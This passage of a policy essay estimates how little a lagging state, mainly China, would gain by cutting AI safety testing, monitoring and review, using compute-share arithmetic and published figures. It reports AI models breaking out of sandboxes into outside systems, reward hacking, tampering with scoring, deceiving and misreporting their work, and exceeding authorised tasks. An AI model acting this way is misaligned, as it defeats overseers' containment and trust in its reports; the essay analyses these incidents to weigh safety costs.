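The second premise of the sceptical argument, that safety's share is small, therefore looks right for research. Monitoring could change that. A developer that monitored all its work at OpenAI's 20 per cent overhead, and also gave 6 per cent of the underlying compute to safety research, would use about 22 per cent of its total compute on safety. Stopping both would leave 28 per cent more for everything else. No company is known to be in that position, so this is best read as a generous upper estimate on current figures.

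### Alexander's estimate for safety rules

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reached a much lower number in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* when he estimated what safety laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would cost American developers. These laws require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

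Alexander based his estimate of testing costs on METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already do similar tests. He put their annual budgets at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a company that had to pay higher salaries. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion. Even at the lower figure, the tests would add only 0.1 per cent to the training cost.

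People at AI laboratories suggested that including staff and delay would make the total about ten times higher, or 1 per cent. He then allowed perhaps another 1 per cent for possible later demands, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are. If costs rose by 2 per cent, a ten-to-one American lead in model size would shrink to about 9.8 to one.

The first step depends heavily on the price of the training run. In Epoch AI's breakdown, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. A sum of $25 million is 0.6 per cent of that, which is six times Alexander's figure but still small.

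Alexander's estimate also covers less than the shares in the table. He estimated only what new laws would add, leaving out the alignment research and monitoring that developers already pay for voluntarily. A laggard that dropped all its safety work would save those costs too, so it could save more than 2 per cent.

The percentage would be higher for a laggard with a smaller budget. If its training run cost a sixteenth as much as the leader's, in line with the estimated compute gap, it would cost about $1.6 billion, and $25 million of tests would be 1.6 per cent of that. Multiplying by ten for staff and delay, as Alexander did, would bring the total to 16 per cent. That multiplier is probably too high for a Chinese developer, because Chinese salaries are lower and a delay costs less when fewer chips sit idle and fewer customers are waiting. Most of the money would go to people, so ending the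 tests would free few chips, and Moonshot's abandoned deal in Indonesia suggests that the money saved might not buy more.

Alexander argues that safety laws help the leader by making developers protect their data centres, which also keeps out Chinese spies. A laggard has fewer secrets that the leader would want to steal, so it loses less by neglecting this protection.

### Krishnan's objections

Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's separate points but thinks Alexander's method misses the main burden. A company can add up what it pays its testers, but it is much harder to measure how often other staff wait for an approval or avoid an idea because of the paperwork. Krishnan's example is Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees. He argues that it slows the business by far more than its 2.5 per cent share of staff, though he grants that preventing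 harm may be worth the delay.

This is plausible, and Alexander's own sources made a similar point when they told him to multiply the cost by ten. But Krishnan doesn't measure the slowdown at Facebook or give a figure for an AI company. If safety rules raised the leader's costs by 10 per cent, a tenfold lead would fall to about ninefold. If they raised costs by half, it would fall to just under sevenfold. Costs would have to rise to ten times their original level to remove the lead. This calculation leaves out Krishnan's concern that lost speed matters more if AI systems soon help to build their successors.

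If a safety review delays one experiment for a week and others are waiting, a laboratory short of chips can run one of those and keep its chips busy. Dropping the review would change the order of the experiments, and perhaps their quality, but not the number the chips can run. A lagging state would gain more if reviews left chips idle, which can happen, particularly when one very large training run has to wait for approval. But a laboratory short of chips has a strong reason to avoid idle time.

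Krishnan also doubts that the brilliant young researchers laboratories compete to hire want more compliance rules. If he is right, a laggard that dropped the rules might attract better staff. A reader replied under his essay that the strong researchers he knew, whatever their speciality, tended to want AI built with some care, and that many of them had moved to Anthropic. Both claims are personal impressions. Even if Krishnan is right, the gain would be in talent, which China is less short of than chips.

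His last objection is that rules accumulate. He points to finance after the 2008 crisis and aviation after the attacks of September 2001, where regulation expanded and stayed. On this view, today's cost of 1 or 2 per cent will grow. Safety costs did rise quickly at OpenAI in 2026, but the immediate cause was the company's own accident, the Hugging Face break-in. Afterwards it added the monitoring, cut its training clusters off from the internet and began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour at each stage of development. Alexander argues that modest precautions can prevent a disaster that would bring much heavier rules. That argument also applies to a state that is behind, because a serious accident could force it to restore safety work quickly and at greater expense.

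## What testing and cautious deployment cost in time

Safety work takes time as well as chips, so a state that lacks chips might hope to save months by cutting it, even if that frees little compute. Whether the state gets its next model sooner depends on how it would have used its chips during the safety work. If a developer pauses a training run and has nothing else to run, its chips sit idle and it loses that computing time. If it tests a finished model while the same chips train the next one, testing delays only the release.

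### A timeline with two months of testing

Suppose a developer trains one model after another on the same chips, taking six months for each, and then tests each finished model for two months. Testing uses few chips, so the developer starts training the next model straight away. It finishes the first two models at the end of months 6 and 12, and releases them at the end of months 8 and 14.

If the developer skips the tests on the first model, users get that model two months sooner. The second still comes out at the end of month 14, because its training began in month 7 either way. If the developer stops testing altogether, every model comes out two months earlier, but the saving doesn't accumulate from one model to the next.

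Dropping the tests saves more time if the chips sit idle during testing, for instance because managers won't approve the next training run until they have seen the results. Each model then takes eight months instead of six, so a developer that drops the tests saves another two months with every model.

| Model | Release if tests run while the next model trains | Release if chips wait for the tests | Release without tests |
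|---|---|---|---|
| First | end of month 8 | end of month 8 | end of month 6 |
| Second | end of month 14 | end of month 16 | end of month 12 |
| Third | end of month 20 | end of month 24 | end of month 18 |
| Sixth | end of month 38 | end of month 48 | end of month 36 |

Real developers' testing falls somewhere between the two kinds. If tests reveal a fault, the developer may need chips to retrain the model, and the fix may occupy engineers who would otherwise prepare the next training run. A laggard that never looked for the fault would save the time needed to fix it, but its users would get the faulty model.

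Skipping tests would also make the lagging state look closer to the leader than it is. Estimates of China's lag compare publicly available models, so releasing a model two months early shortens the estimated lag by two months, even though the developer has the same model either way.

### When an early release speeds up the next model

An early release can help indirectly, most obviously by bringing in two more months of revenue, which the developer can spend on chips. This works for a company whose main problem is money, but export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Serving the new customers also requires chips, which the developer may have to take from research.

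Users' questions and complaints also show a developer where its model fails and provide data for training the next one. Chinese developers often get less of this data than American ones. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, explained in mid-2025 that Chinese developers let anyone download their models partly because they lacked the chips to serve everyone themselves. When another company hosts a copy, users' conversations go to that company, and the original developer may never see them.

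The developer can also use the new model in its own research, to write code or run experiments, without releasing it to the public. This could matter a great deal if models come to do most of that research unsupervised. OpenAI divides a model's progress into research, use by its own employees and use by outsiders, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. A delay at the last review keeps the model from customers while OpenAI's researchers go on using it. To speed up its research, a laggard would have to cut the review that comes before employees use the model.

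### How long developers test

Developers seldom publish how long they test their models, and the best-known figures come from a Financial Times report of April 2025. According to City AM's summary, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4, released in March 2023, but by 2025 was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also describes a fall from months to days. The two periods may not cover the same work, since six months is long enough to include changing the model as well as testing it.

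Testing can also overlap with training. In the system card for its o1 models, a safety report published with the release, OpenAI wrote that outside testers had access from early August to mid-September 2024, about six weeks. They tested versions from different stages of training. OpenAI released the first o1 model that September, so at least some of the testing took place before the model was finished and did not delay its release. However, tests on an unfinished version may miss faults that appear later.

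The closest thing to a testing period in 2026 is the four weeks before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. On 7 August, OpenAI said that Astra might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks, and it paused part of the model's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the pause could delay the release, though OpenAI had not announced a date. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra came out on 3 September, so the pause delayed it by 27 days at most. OpenAI spent part of that time building new safeguards, so the tests alone took less.

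These few figures all come from one company and don't show a steady trend. They suggest that a laggard could save a few days per release if it had been testing as OpenAI reportedly did in early 2025, and up to four weeks if it had been as careful as OpenAI was with Astra. It could bring a release forward by half a year only if it still tested for as long as OpenAI tested GPT-4.

### The halts of 2026

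Halting training can delay a developer more than testing a finished model does, because a halt may leave chips idle. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in 2026 and described the halts in their own posts.

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reopened a restricted route fairly quickly, then went through the remaining jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run longer, until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it was still holding back some small experimental runs.

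Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer products continued during the halt. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures.

As a rough upper limit, a company that left every chip idle for two weeks would lose just under 4 per cent of a year's compute. If the paused work normally used a quarter of the chips (a figure assumed for illustration) and only those chips sat idle, the company would lose about 1 per cent. OpenAI probably lost less than that because it could use the chips for other work, but its most important run still started late.

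A second halt followed in late September, when OpenAI announced that it would pause training of its most advanced models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. An AI agent in training had reached an outside chatbot from an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off from the internet. OpenAI then used a large amount of compute to run AI agents that searched its training systems for weaknesses, and they found flaws in almost every service with limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so this halt probably lasted little more than a week.

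Anthropic's halt was narrower. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in *environments*, which are sets of automatically scored tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused the riskier environments for several weeks after its own models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. By 31 August most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, though some environments were still awaiting manual review. It had also paused outside testers' hacking evaluations of unreleased models.

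The LessWrong essay *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes the pause in training environments as the more important of the two, and plausibly much more expensive. It notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 around the same time. The essay's guess is that this model had finished training some time before and Anthropic had spent the last few weeks clearing it for release. That would fit the timeline above, with one model being prepared for release while later training was paused.

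Anthropic had also slowed itself down earlier in the year. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system that runs them. Training can continue during such a freeze, and Anthropic doesn't say how much of it stopped. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off pretraining and reinforcement learning, and stopped work on most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. These measures mainly took up staff time, whereas Chinese developers are shortest of chips.

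OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra delayed a product. The company had planned to release the model in October, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

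Customers therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improved Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out. But they got a different model, GPT-6.2, which OpenAI describes as its most capable for complex professional work. A laggard in the same position could have released GPT-6.1 in October, even though that model tended to go beyond its instructions, but it might not have had GPT-6.2 any sooner.

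### Whether weak safety work costs time later

Several of these halts followed containment failures, which suggests that a developer that neglects safety may lose the time it saved. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in supports this. After later tests, the company believed that the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the incident. It had not extended its monitoring to every research job that used tools, and after the incident it had to stop work to do so.

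But OpenAI and Anthropic chose to stop. Anthropic paused some training in August even though, as Axios noted, it had dropped an earlier promise to pause if its models became too capable to control. A government bent on speed could tell its developers to carry on after an accident, but other countries might then retaliate. Chinese developers rent chips abroad, and if a Chinese model attacked a host country's networks, that country would have a reason to end the arrangement. No such case is known.

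The summer's incidents also happened during safety evaluations, for which OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off the usual safeguards to measure how well their models could hack. A developer that never ran such tests would have avoided these accidents, though its models would still have had the same abilities. OpenAI's September incident is better evidence for the inference because it happened in ordinary training, which a laggard can't skip.

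Prevention may also use more compute than the halts would waste. OpenAI's monitoring takes about a sixth of the compute used for the work it covers, or nearly nine weeks of computing a year. Monitoring would save more compute than it uses only if it prevented more than four two-week halts a year. This comparison leaves out the engineering work after each accident and the harm to others, but it shows that a developer interested only in speed might reasonably accept the halts.

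The case is much stronger for quality control in training. A model can learn to *reward hack*, meaning that it earns a high score without doing the task properly. Fortune (2026) reported in September that both companies blamed the summer's incidents partly on their training environments, where this can happen. In February, Anthropic found that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer in its code and adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. If it had noticed later, it would have had to discard more training or keep a worse model. It had not noticed reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7 until late in training.

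During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of its environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings. A model that practises on a broken task uses chip time but learns little or the wrong thing. A developer short of compute therefore has reason to find such tasks even if it cares nothing about safety.

Anthropic also tested what happens without this kind of control. It trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems, tampered with its own scoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training did not behave nearly as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

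That experiment used only faulty environments, whereas a careless developer would train on a mixture, so it exaggerates the effect of carelessness alone. It also measured bad behaviour, not lost time. Still, a developer would have to repair such a model before selling it or letting it work on its own code. A laggard would be more likely to regret cutting checks on its training environments than any other safety work described here.

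### Putting models to work sooner

A state can also save time after release by putting models into factories, offices and weapons with fewer precautions. Deployment needs no new training run, so a shortage of chips slows it less than it slows the development of better models.

Cautious deployment slows users down. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and planned to widen access for defensive work later. Its monitoring can also pause or stop legitimate tasks. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes happen to users whose work had nothing to do with security, but did not say how often. A state without these precautions would get a little more use out of the same model.

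The broader argument is that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander writes that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in making chips. Until then, it accepts models one or two years behind the American ones and relies on its strength in manufacturing and infrastructure to put them to use. Its government can also override objections about lost jobs and intellectual property more easily. Alexander bases this mostly on personal conversations and gives no data on adoption. The lag is now shorter than he assumed, so faster adoption would have less to make up for.

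Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that users don't always choose the most capable model, and also care about price, speed and reliability. Chinese developers have had to learn to use compute efficiently, which helps with price and speed. But a developer that cuts testing puts reliability at risk, and a factory manager has little use for a model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did.

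How much faster a laggard could adopt AI depends on what was slowing adoption. A firm that wants to use AI has to connect it to its equipment, train staff and change how people work, all of which takes time with or without safety checks. Alexander's example of a law that slows adoption is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires institutions that use AI in decisions to carry out yearly assessments for discrimination, tell the people affected and let them appeal. He argues that rules against catastrophic AI risks hardly affect ordinary users, apart from places such as biological laboratories and missile silos. If so, dropping those rules would speed up a laggard's adoption only slightly.

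Faster adoption puts the laggard ahead only if it saves more time than the laggard lost by getting the capability later. Suppose the leader takes 12 months to bring a new capability into wide use in its factories, and the laggard gets the same capability seven months after the leader. The laggard finishes first only if it needs less than five months. If it also needs 12 months, and safety checks account for two of them, dropping the checks leaves it five months behind instead of seven. If the leader is so cautious that it needs 20 months, a laggard that needs ten finishes three months earlier.

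The United States doesn't seem inclined to leave such an opening in military use, where a head start might matter most. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who ordered the military to adopt AI widely and said that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of imperfect alignment. Arbel and Tokson warn that such competition pushes armed forces to hand too many decisions to machines, and note that Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can find and attack targets without explicit human permission.

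### Chips for serving users

Faster adoption also requires chips. Mint reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 model ran so slowly after its release in July 2025 that users complained, and the company publicly acknowledged the complaints within days. Chinese users of AI services were also hitting usage limits and losing connections. DeepSeek reportedly delayed its next model to avoid the same problems. Cutting safety tests would not have helped DeepSeek, because it did not have enough chips to run the model.

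Mint judged at the time that running models, more than training them, was the main bottleneck for Chinese AI. In April 2025 the United States had stopped sales of the H20, the Nvidia chip that Chinese companies preferred for running models, and it lifted the ban only that summer. Chip supply has changed since, and by late 2026 the shortage was also delaying the training of new models.

As a rough illustration, suppose the leader has 16 times as much compute, both countries use the same share of it to serve users, and their models need equal compute per answer. The laggard can then give only a sixteenth as many answers as the leader. If it switches to a smaller model that needs a quarter of the compute per answer, it can give a quarter as many. Alibaba released a model in July 2025 that was about a quarter the size of Kimi K2 and correspondingly cheaper to run.

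A government can also decide who gets the chips. It could give factories and the armed forces priority over chatbots, and use small models that run on phones, laptops or drones without a data centre. A laggard might then use AI more widely than the leader in the areas it cares about most.

The gap in capability would remain, and some tasks need the stronger model. OpenAI found in tests that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combine them into a working attack. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking ability, a level above "High", which is how it had treated earlier models since February. A state would not gain that ability by installing a weaker model in every office. It could fall further behind, because chips that serve those offices are not available to train the next model.

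## How much of the gap the savings would close

Skipping tests can bring a release forward by weeks, but it brings the next model closer only if the freed chips speed up research. How much they would help a state that is behind depends on the share of its compute that goes to safety (s), the share that already goes to capability research (x), and the compute gap (R). Given values for these, simple arithmetic can test two premises of the sceptical argument, that freed compute yields less than proportional progress and that the gap is much larger than the gain.

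### The share of the compute gap

Suppose a laggard stops all its safety work and gives the chips to capability research. Its research compute then grows by the factor

m = (x + s) / x

With the shares that Gan assumes for a leading developer, x is 50 per cent and s is 5 per cent, so m is 55/50, or 1.10. If the leader has 16 times as much compute, divides it the same way and keeps up its own safety work, its advantage in research compute falls from 16 times to about 14.5 times.

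By plain subtraction, the laggard has gained 0.1 of the 15 units of compute it was missing, or 0.7 per cent. But subtraction treats the fifteenth extra unit as worth as much as the first. In practice, capability rises by roughly the same amount each time compute doubles. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that this pattern has held approximately over many orders of magnitude of training compute. It therefore makes more sense to count doublings, which is what a logarithmic scale does. A gap of 16 is four doublings, and a factor of 1.10 is about a seventh of one doubling. In general,

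share of the gap closed = ln m / ln R

where ln is the natural logarithm. For m = 1.10 and R = 16, the share is 3.4 per cent. The table gives other cases, all with x at 50 per cent.

| Safety share s | Factor m | Share closed of a gap of 16 | Share closed of a gap of 4 | Share closed of a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.10 | 3.4% | 6.9% | 14% |
| 10% | 1.20 | 6.6% | 13% | 26% |
| 20% | 1.40 | 12% | 24% | 49% |

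The first row is closest to what is known. Anthropic's figure of 6 per cent of research compute gives a factor of 1.06, which closes about 2 per cent of a 16-fold gap. The generous upper estimate for a developer that monitors everything, 22 per cent of all compute, gives a factor of 1.44 and closes 13 per cent of the gap.

To close a 16-fold gap completely, m would have to be 16, which means the laggard's safety work would have to be using 15 times as much compute as its capability research. For a developer with no customers, that would be 94 per cent of its chips. No developer is known to devote close to that share to safety.

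A laggard that wants more research compute could take it from its customers instead of from safety work. In Gan's allocation, customers get 45 per cent of the chips, nine times safety's share. Moving all of those chips into research would multiply research compute by 1.9 and close 23 per cent of a 16-fold gap, but the developer would lose its revenue.

Test scores give a rough check on the size of the gain. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, or about 4.5 points per doubling. On that estimate, 10 per cent more training compute adds 0.6 points, which is less than the one-point difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. A sixteenfold gap in training compute is worth about 18 points.

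Extra research compute also helps a developer find better methods, which might eventually roughly double the gain from the savings. But the leader's larger budget helps it find better methods too, so the gap also grows, and the savings close about the same share of it.

### From compute to months

If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, growth alone would supply 10 per cent more compute in about 0.8 months. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, which means doubling every seven months. At that rate, a 10 per cent increase would take just under a month.

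The 0.8 months is also the most time a laggard could save, as long as its compute keeps doubling every six months. By dropping safety work today, it gets the research compute it would otherwise have had 0.8 months from now. But it starts using that compute with today's model and methods, so it is always a little less than 0.8 months ahead of its old schedule.

At six months per doubling, a sixteenfold gap equals 24 months of growth. The actual lag is only six to seven months, because the laggard also learns from the leader. The 0.8 months saved is about an eighth of that lag, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 24 months. But one-eighth overstates the benefit of cutting safety work, because extra chips speed up only the progress that the laggard makes through its own research.

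### How much sooner a capability would arrive

To find out how much of the 0.8 months a laggard would really gain, one needs a model of how compute turns into progress. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, derives a formula for the date at which a developer reaches a given capability. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the path to 1 at the end, and it rises at the pace

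pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the developer's total compute, so xK is the compute it uses for capability research. The exponent ε sets how strongly the pace responds to that compute. If ε is 0.5, quadrupling the research compute doubles the pace. The term φ(F) is the help researchers get from the models they have already built, which grows as the models improve.

The derivation has three steps.

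1. Divide both sides by φ(F). The right side is now (xK)^ε, which Gan calls research capacity, and it depends only on compute.
2. Add up both sides over the whole path. The left side becomes a fixed total, the amount of research it takes to get from start to finish at any speed. On the right, compute grows exponentially at a rate g, so research capacity grows at the rate γ = εg. Over T months it adds up to x^ε × K₀^ε × (e^(γT) − 1)/γ, where K₀ is the compute at the start.
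3. Compare this with a reference developer that uses the share x₀ and takes T₀ months. Both have to accumulate the same total, so the two expressions are equal, and K₀ and γ cancel outside the brackets.

The result is

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

The left side is the factor by which research capacity has grown by the time the developer finishes. In Gan's scenario, the reference developer gives 50 per cent of its compute to capability research and takes 18 months. Compute doubles every six months and ε is 0.5, so research capacity doubles every 12 months and grows by a factor of 2.83 over the 18 months.

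If the developer moves its 5 per cent safety share into research, x becomes 55 per cent. The term (50/55)^0.5 is then 0.953, and the right side is 1 + 0.953 × 1.83, or 2.74. Research capacity grows by that factor in about 17.5 months, so dropping safety work shortens an 18-month path by half a month, or 16 days. Over a path of six months, about the time between Moonshot's major releases so far, it would save about a week.

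In Gan's example, by contrast, halving the research share from 50 to 25 per cent delays arrival by only 4.1 months, from 18 to 22.1. The delay is small because the slower developer does more of its work later, when it has more compute.

All these inputs are assumptions. The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and cover the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan chose the exponent and the growth rate, and says the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The saving does not depend on one of the more speculative assumptions, that research becomes ten times as fast by the end for the same compute, because φ(F) drops out of the formula.

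The exponent does make a difference. The next table keeps the path at 18 months and varies it.

| Exponent ε | Faster pace from 10% more research compute | Months saved if s is 5% | Months saved if s is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.4% | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.7 | 2.5 |

If the exponent is 1, progress is proportional to compute and the third premise is false. Even so, a laggard with a 5 per cent safety share would save only about three weeks in 18 months. The sceptical argument therefore does not depend on the third premise, as long as the safety share is small.

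A laggard may also gain less than a leader from extra compute for experiments, because it should need fewer experiments of its own if it can see which methods worked for the leader. Epoch AI looked for signs of this in company accounts, checking whether developers that follow others use a larger share of their research compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, and Epoch AI considers the evidence, which covers three companies, inconclusive.

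The saving is larger when compute grows more slowly, which matters for China because the new American rule may cut off much of its rented capacity. If the laggard's compute stopped growing, 10 per cent more research compute would shorten an 18-month path by 0.8 months at an exponent of 0.5 (about nine days more than with growing compute) and by 1.6 months at an exponent of 1 (about four weeks more). But the laggard would also fall behind much faster because it lacked new chips.

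*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a second model, in which a follower is six months behind a leader and gets most of its progress from the leader's work. If the leader halted, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. Slowing the follower's own research by 10 per cent would add about 0.6 months. Dropping safety work would speed up its research by about 5 per cent, which would save roughly 0.3 months. By contrast, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

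If the leader keeps advancing, the gain is smaller still. As the follower gets closer, it has less to learn from the leader, and this cancels most of what its own research has added. On a simplified version of Gan's assumptions, with constant speeds, a six-month lag would eventually shrink by only two or three days. That figure depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader. Gan's model implies about 80 per cent, but nobody has measured it.

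### Moving engineers as well as chips

Stopping safety work also frees skilled people, who can make better use of scarce chips. A lagging state might move its safety engineers to efficiency work, such as writing faster training code or developing methods that learn more from the same amount of computing.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about what extra brainpower could do when compute is limited. The researchers thought extra brainpower could probably produce significantly more insight from the same chips. People could design better experiments, remove subtle bugs, stop some runs early, test ideas at smaller scale, and favour improvements that need no large experiments. But the interviews were about a future with abundant AI labour, which is very different from reassigning a few safety teams. The researchers also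 expected the time experiments take to remain a limit.

There are no good figures for how many researchers at AI companies work on safety, but if a tenth do, moving them all would give capability research 11 per cent more people. Economists often estimate the value of an extra input from its share of costs. If a company spends its money well, 1 per cent more of an input that makes up a third of its spending raises output by roughly a third of 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. On that basis, 11 per cent more researchers would add about 3.6 per cent to the research effort.

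The same paper cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. If that progress ran 3.6 per cent faster, the laggard would be about 4 per cent more efficient after a year than otherwise. Combined with the freed compute, this is a 1.14-fold gain, which would close about 5 per cent of a 16-fold gap.

A third is probably too high for a state short of chips. The cost-share method assumes a company can buy as much of each input as it wants. A Chinese developer that cannot get enough chips has more researchers per chip than it would choose, so an extra researcher adds less, and an extra chip adds more, than the method assumes.

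How much less depends on how well people can replace compute. The best attempt to measure this produced two opposite answers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to wages. It estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, which is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. A value above 1 means the two can replace each other fairly easily.

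Whitfill and Wu's first model gave an estimate of 2.58, which implies that a laboratory short of chips could make up for part of the shortage with more people. Their second model counted experiments close to the size of the newest models instead of raw compute, because larger models need larger tests. It gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the estimate isn't statistically different from zero. At zero, more researchers add nothing unless they also get more experiments.

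Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no data on research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that if the true ratio changed a lot, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The second model seems more relevant to a laggard trying to match the leader's largest AI models, since the laggard's researchers would need to run experiments at a scale for which it hardly has enough chips.

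Other authors take opposite positions without settling the question. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill and two colleagues, assumes that progress in algorithms depends only on compute for experiments, on the grounds that this is plausible and mathematically convenient. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson argues that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates from other fields suggest.

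Cunningham and colleagues suggest some ways to find out. A laboratory could give randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute and compare their results. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

Efficiency work also has limits. If a piece of training code already uses half of what a chip can do, engineers can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues cite findings that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A laggard with smaller training runs would then gain less from each new method than the leader.

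### When the answer would change

To close half of a gap of R, a laggard must multiply its research compute by √R. For cuts to safety work to free enough compute, that work must have used √R − 1 times as much as capability research. That is three times as much at a gap of 16, an equal amount at a gap of 4, and 41 per cent as much at a gap of 2. If capability research takes half of all compute, the last figure is about 21 per cent of the total. On the same assumption, a laggard that uses 5 per cent of its compute for safety could close half of the gap only if the leader had no more than 1.21 times its compute.

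The savings matter most when R is small, because there is less distance left to cover. The gain is still 10 per cent more research compute, worth at most 0.8 months. A laggard that got from a gap of 16 to a gap of 2 would have closed three quarters of the distance by obtaining chips. Dropping safety work would then help decide a race that was already close enough for a few weeks to matter.

The savings also matter more when safety work is large compared with capability research, as it can be at a developer that uses most of its chips to serve users. If capability research gets only 20 per cent of the compute and safety work 5 per cent, m is 1.25 and the cut closes 8 per cent of a gap of 16. Such a developer could speed up its research much more by serving fewer users. If safety work had a 20 per cent share, cutting it could take nearly two months off an 18-month path at an exponent of 0.5.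 The only published figure of that size for a whole developer is OpenAI's old pledge of a fixed amount of compute.

The result could be quite different for a state whose chips stood idle because it had too few researchers to use them. If its research sped up in proportion to staff, moving a tenth of its researchers from safety to capability work would leave it 13 per cent more efficient after a year, which is more than the freed compute would give it. If a third of its researchers worked on safety, moving them would make its research 50 per cent faster. China, however, is shorter of chips than of researchers.

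## How much safety work Chinese developers have left to cut

A state that drops safety work frees only the compute, staff and time that its developers now put into it. The main calculations so far used a safety share of 5 per cent for the laggard, which Gan had assumed for a leading developer. No Chinese developer has published its own share.

Outside assessments offer indirect evidence of how much safety work Chinese developers do. Some grade what companies disclose, and others test how models behave. A company may do a good deal of safety work without disclosing it, and its model may fail a test even if the company worked hard on another danger, or tried to address the one tested without success.

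### What the companies publish

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts, one of them from Beijing, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
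|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |

Z.ai and DeepSeek both got a D in the previous edition, from winter 2025. The risk assessment grade is the most relevant here because it covers tests for dangerous capabilities and checks by outsiders. All three Chinese companies failed it. None has published a safety framework, which sets out the dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Reviewers wrote that leaving the most serious risks entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity".

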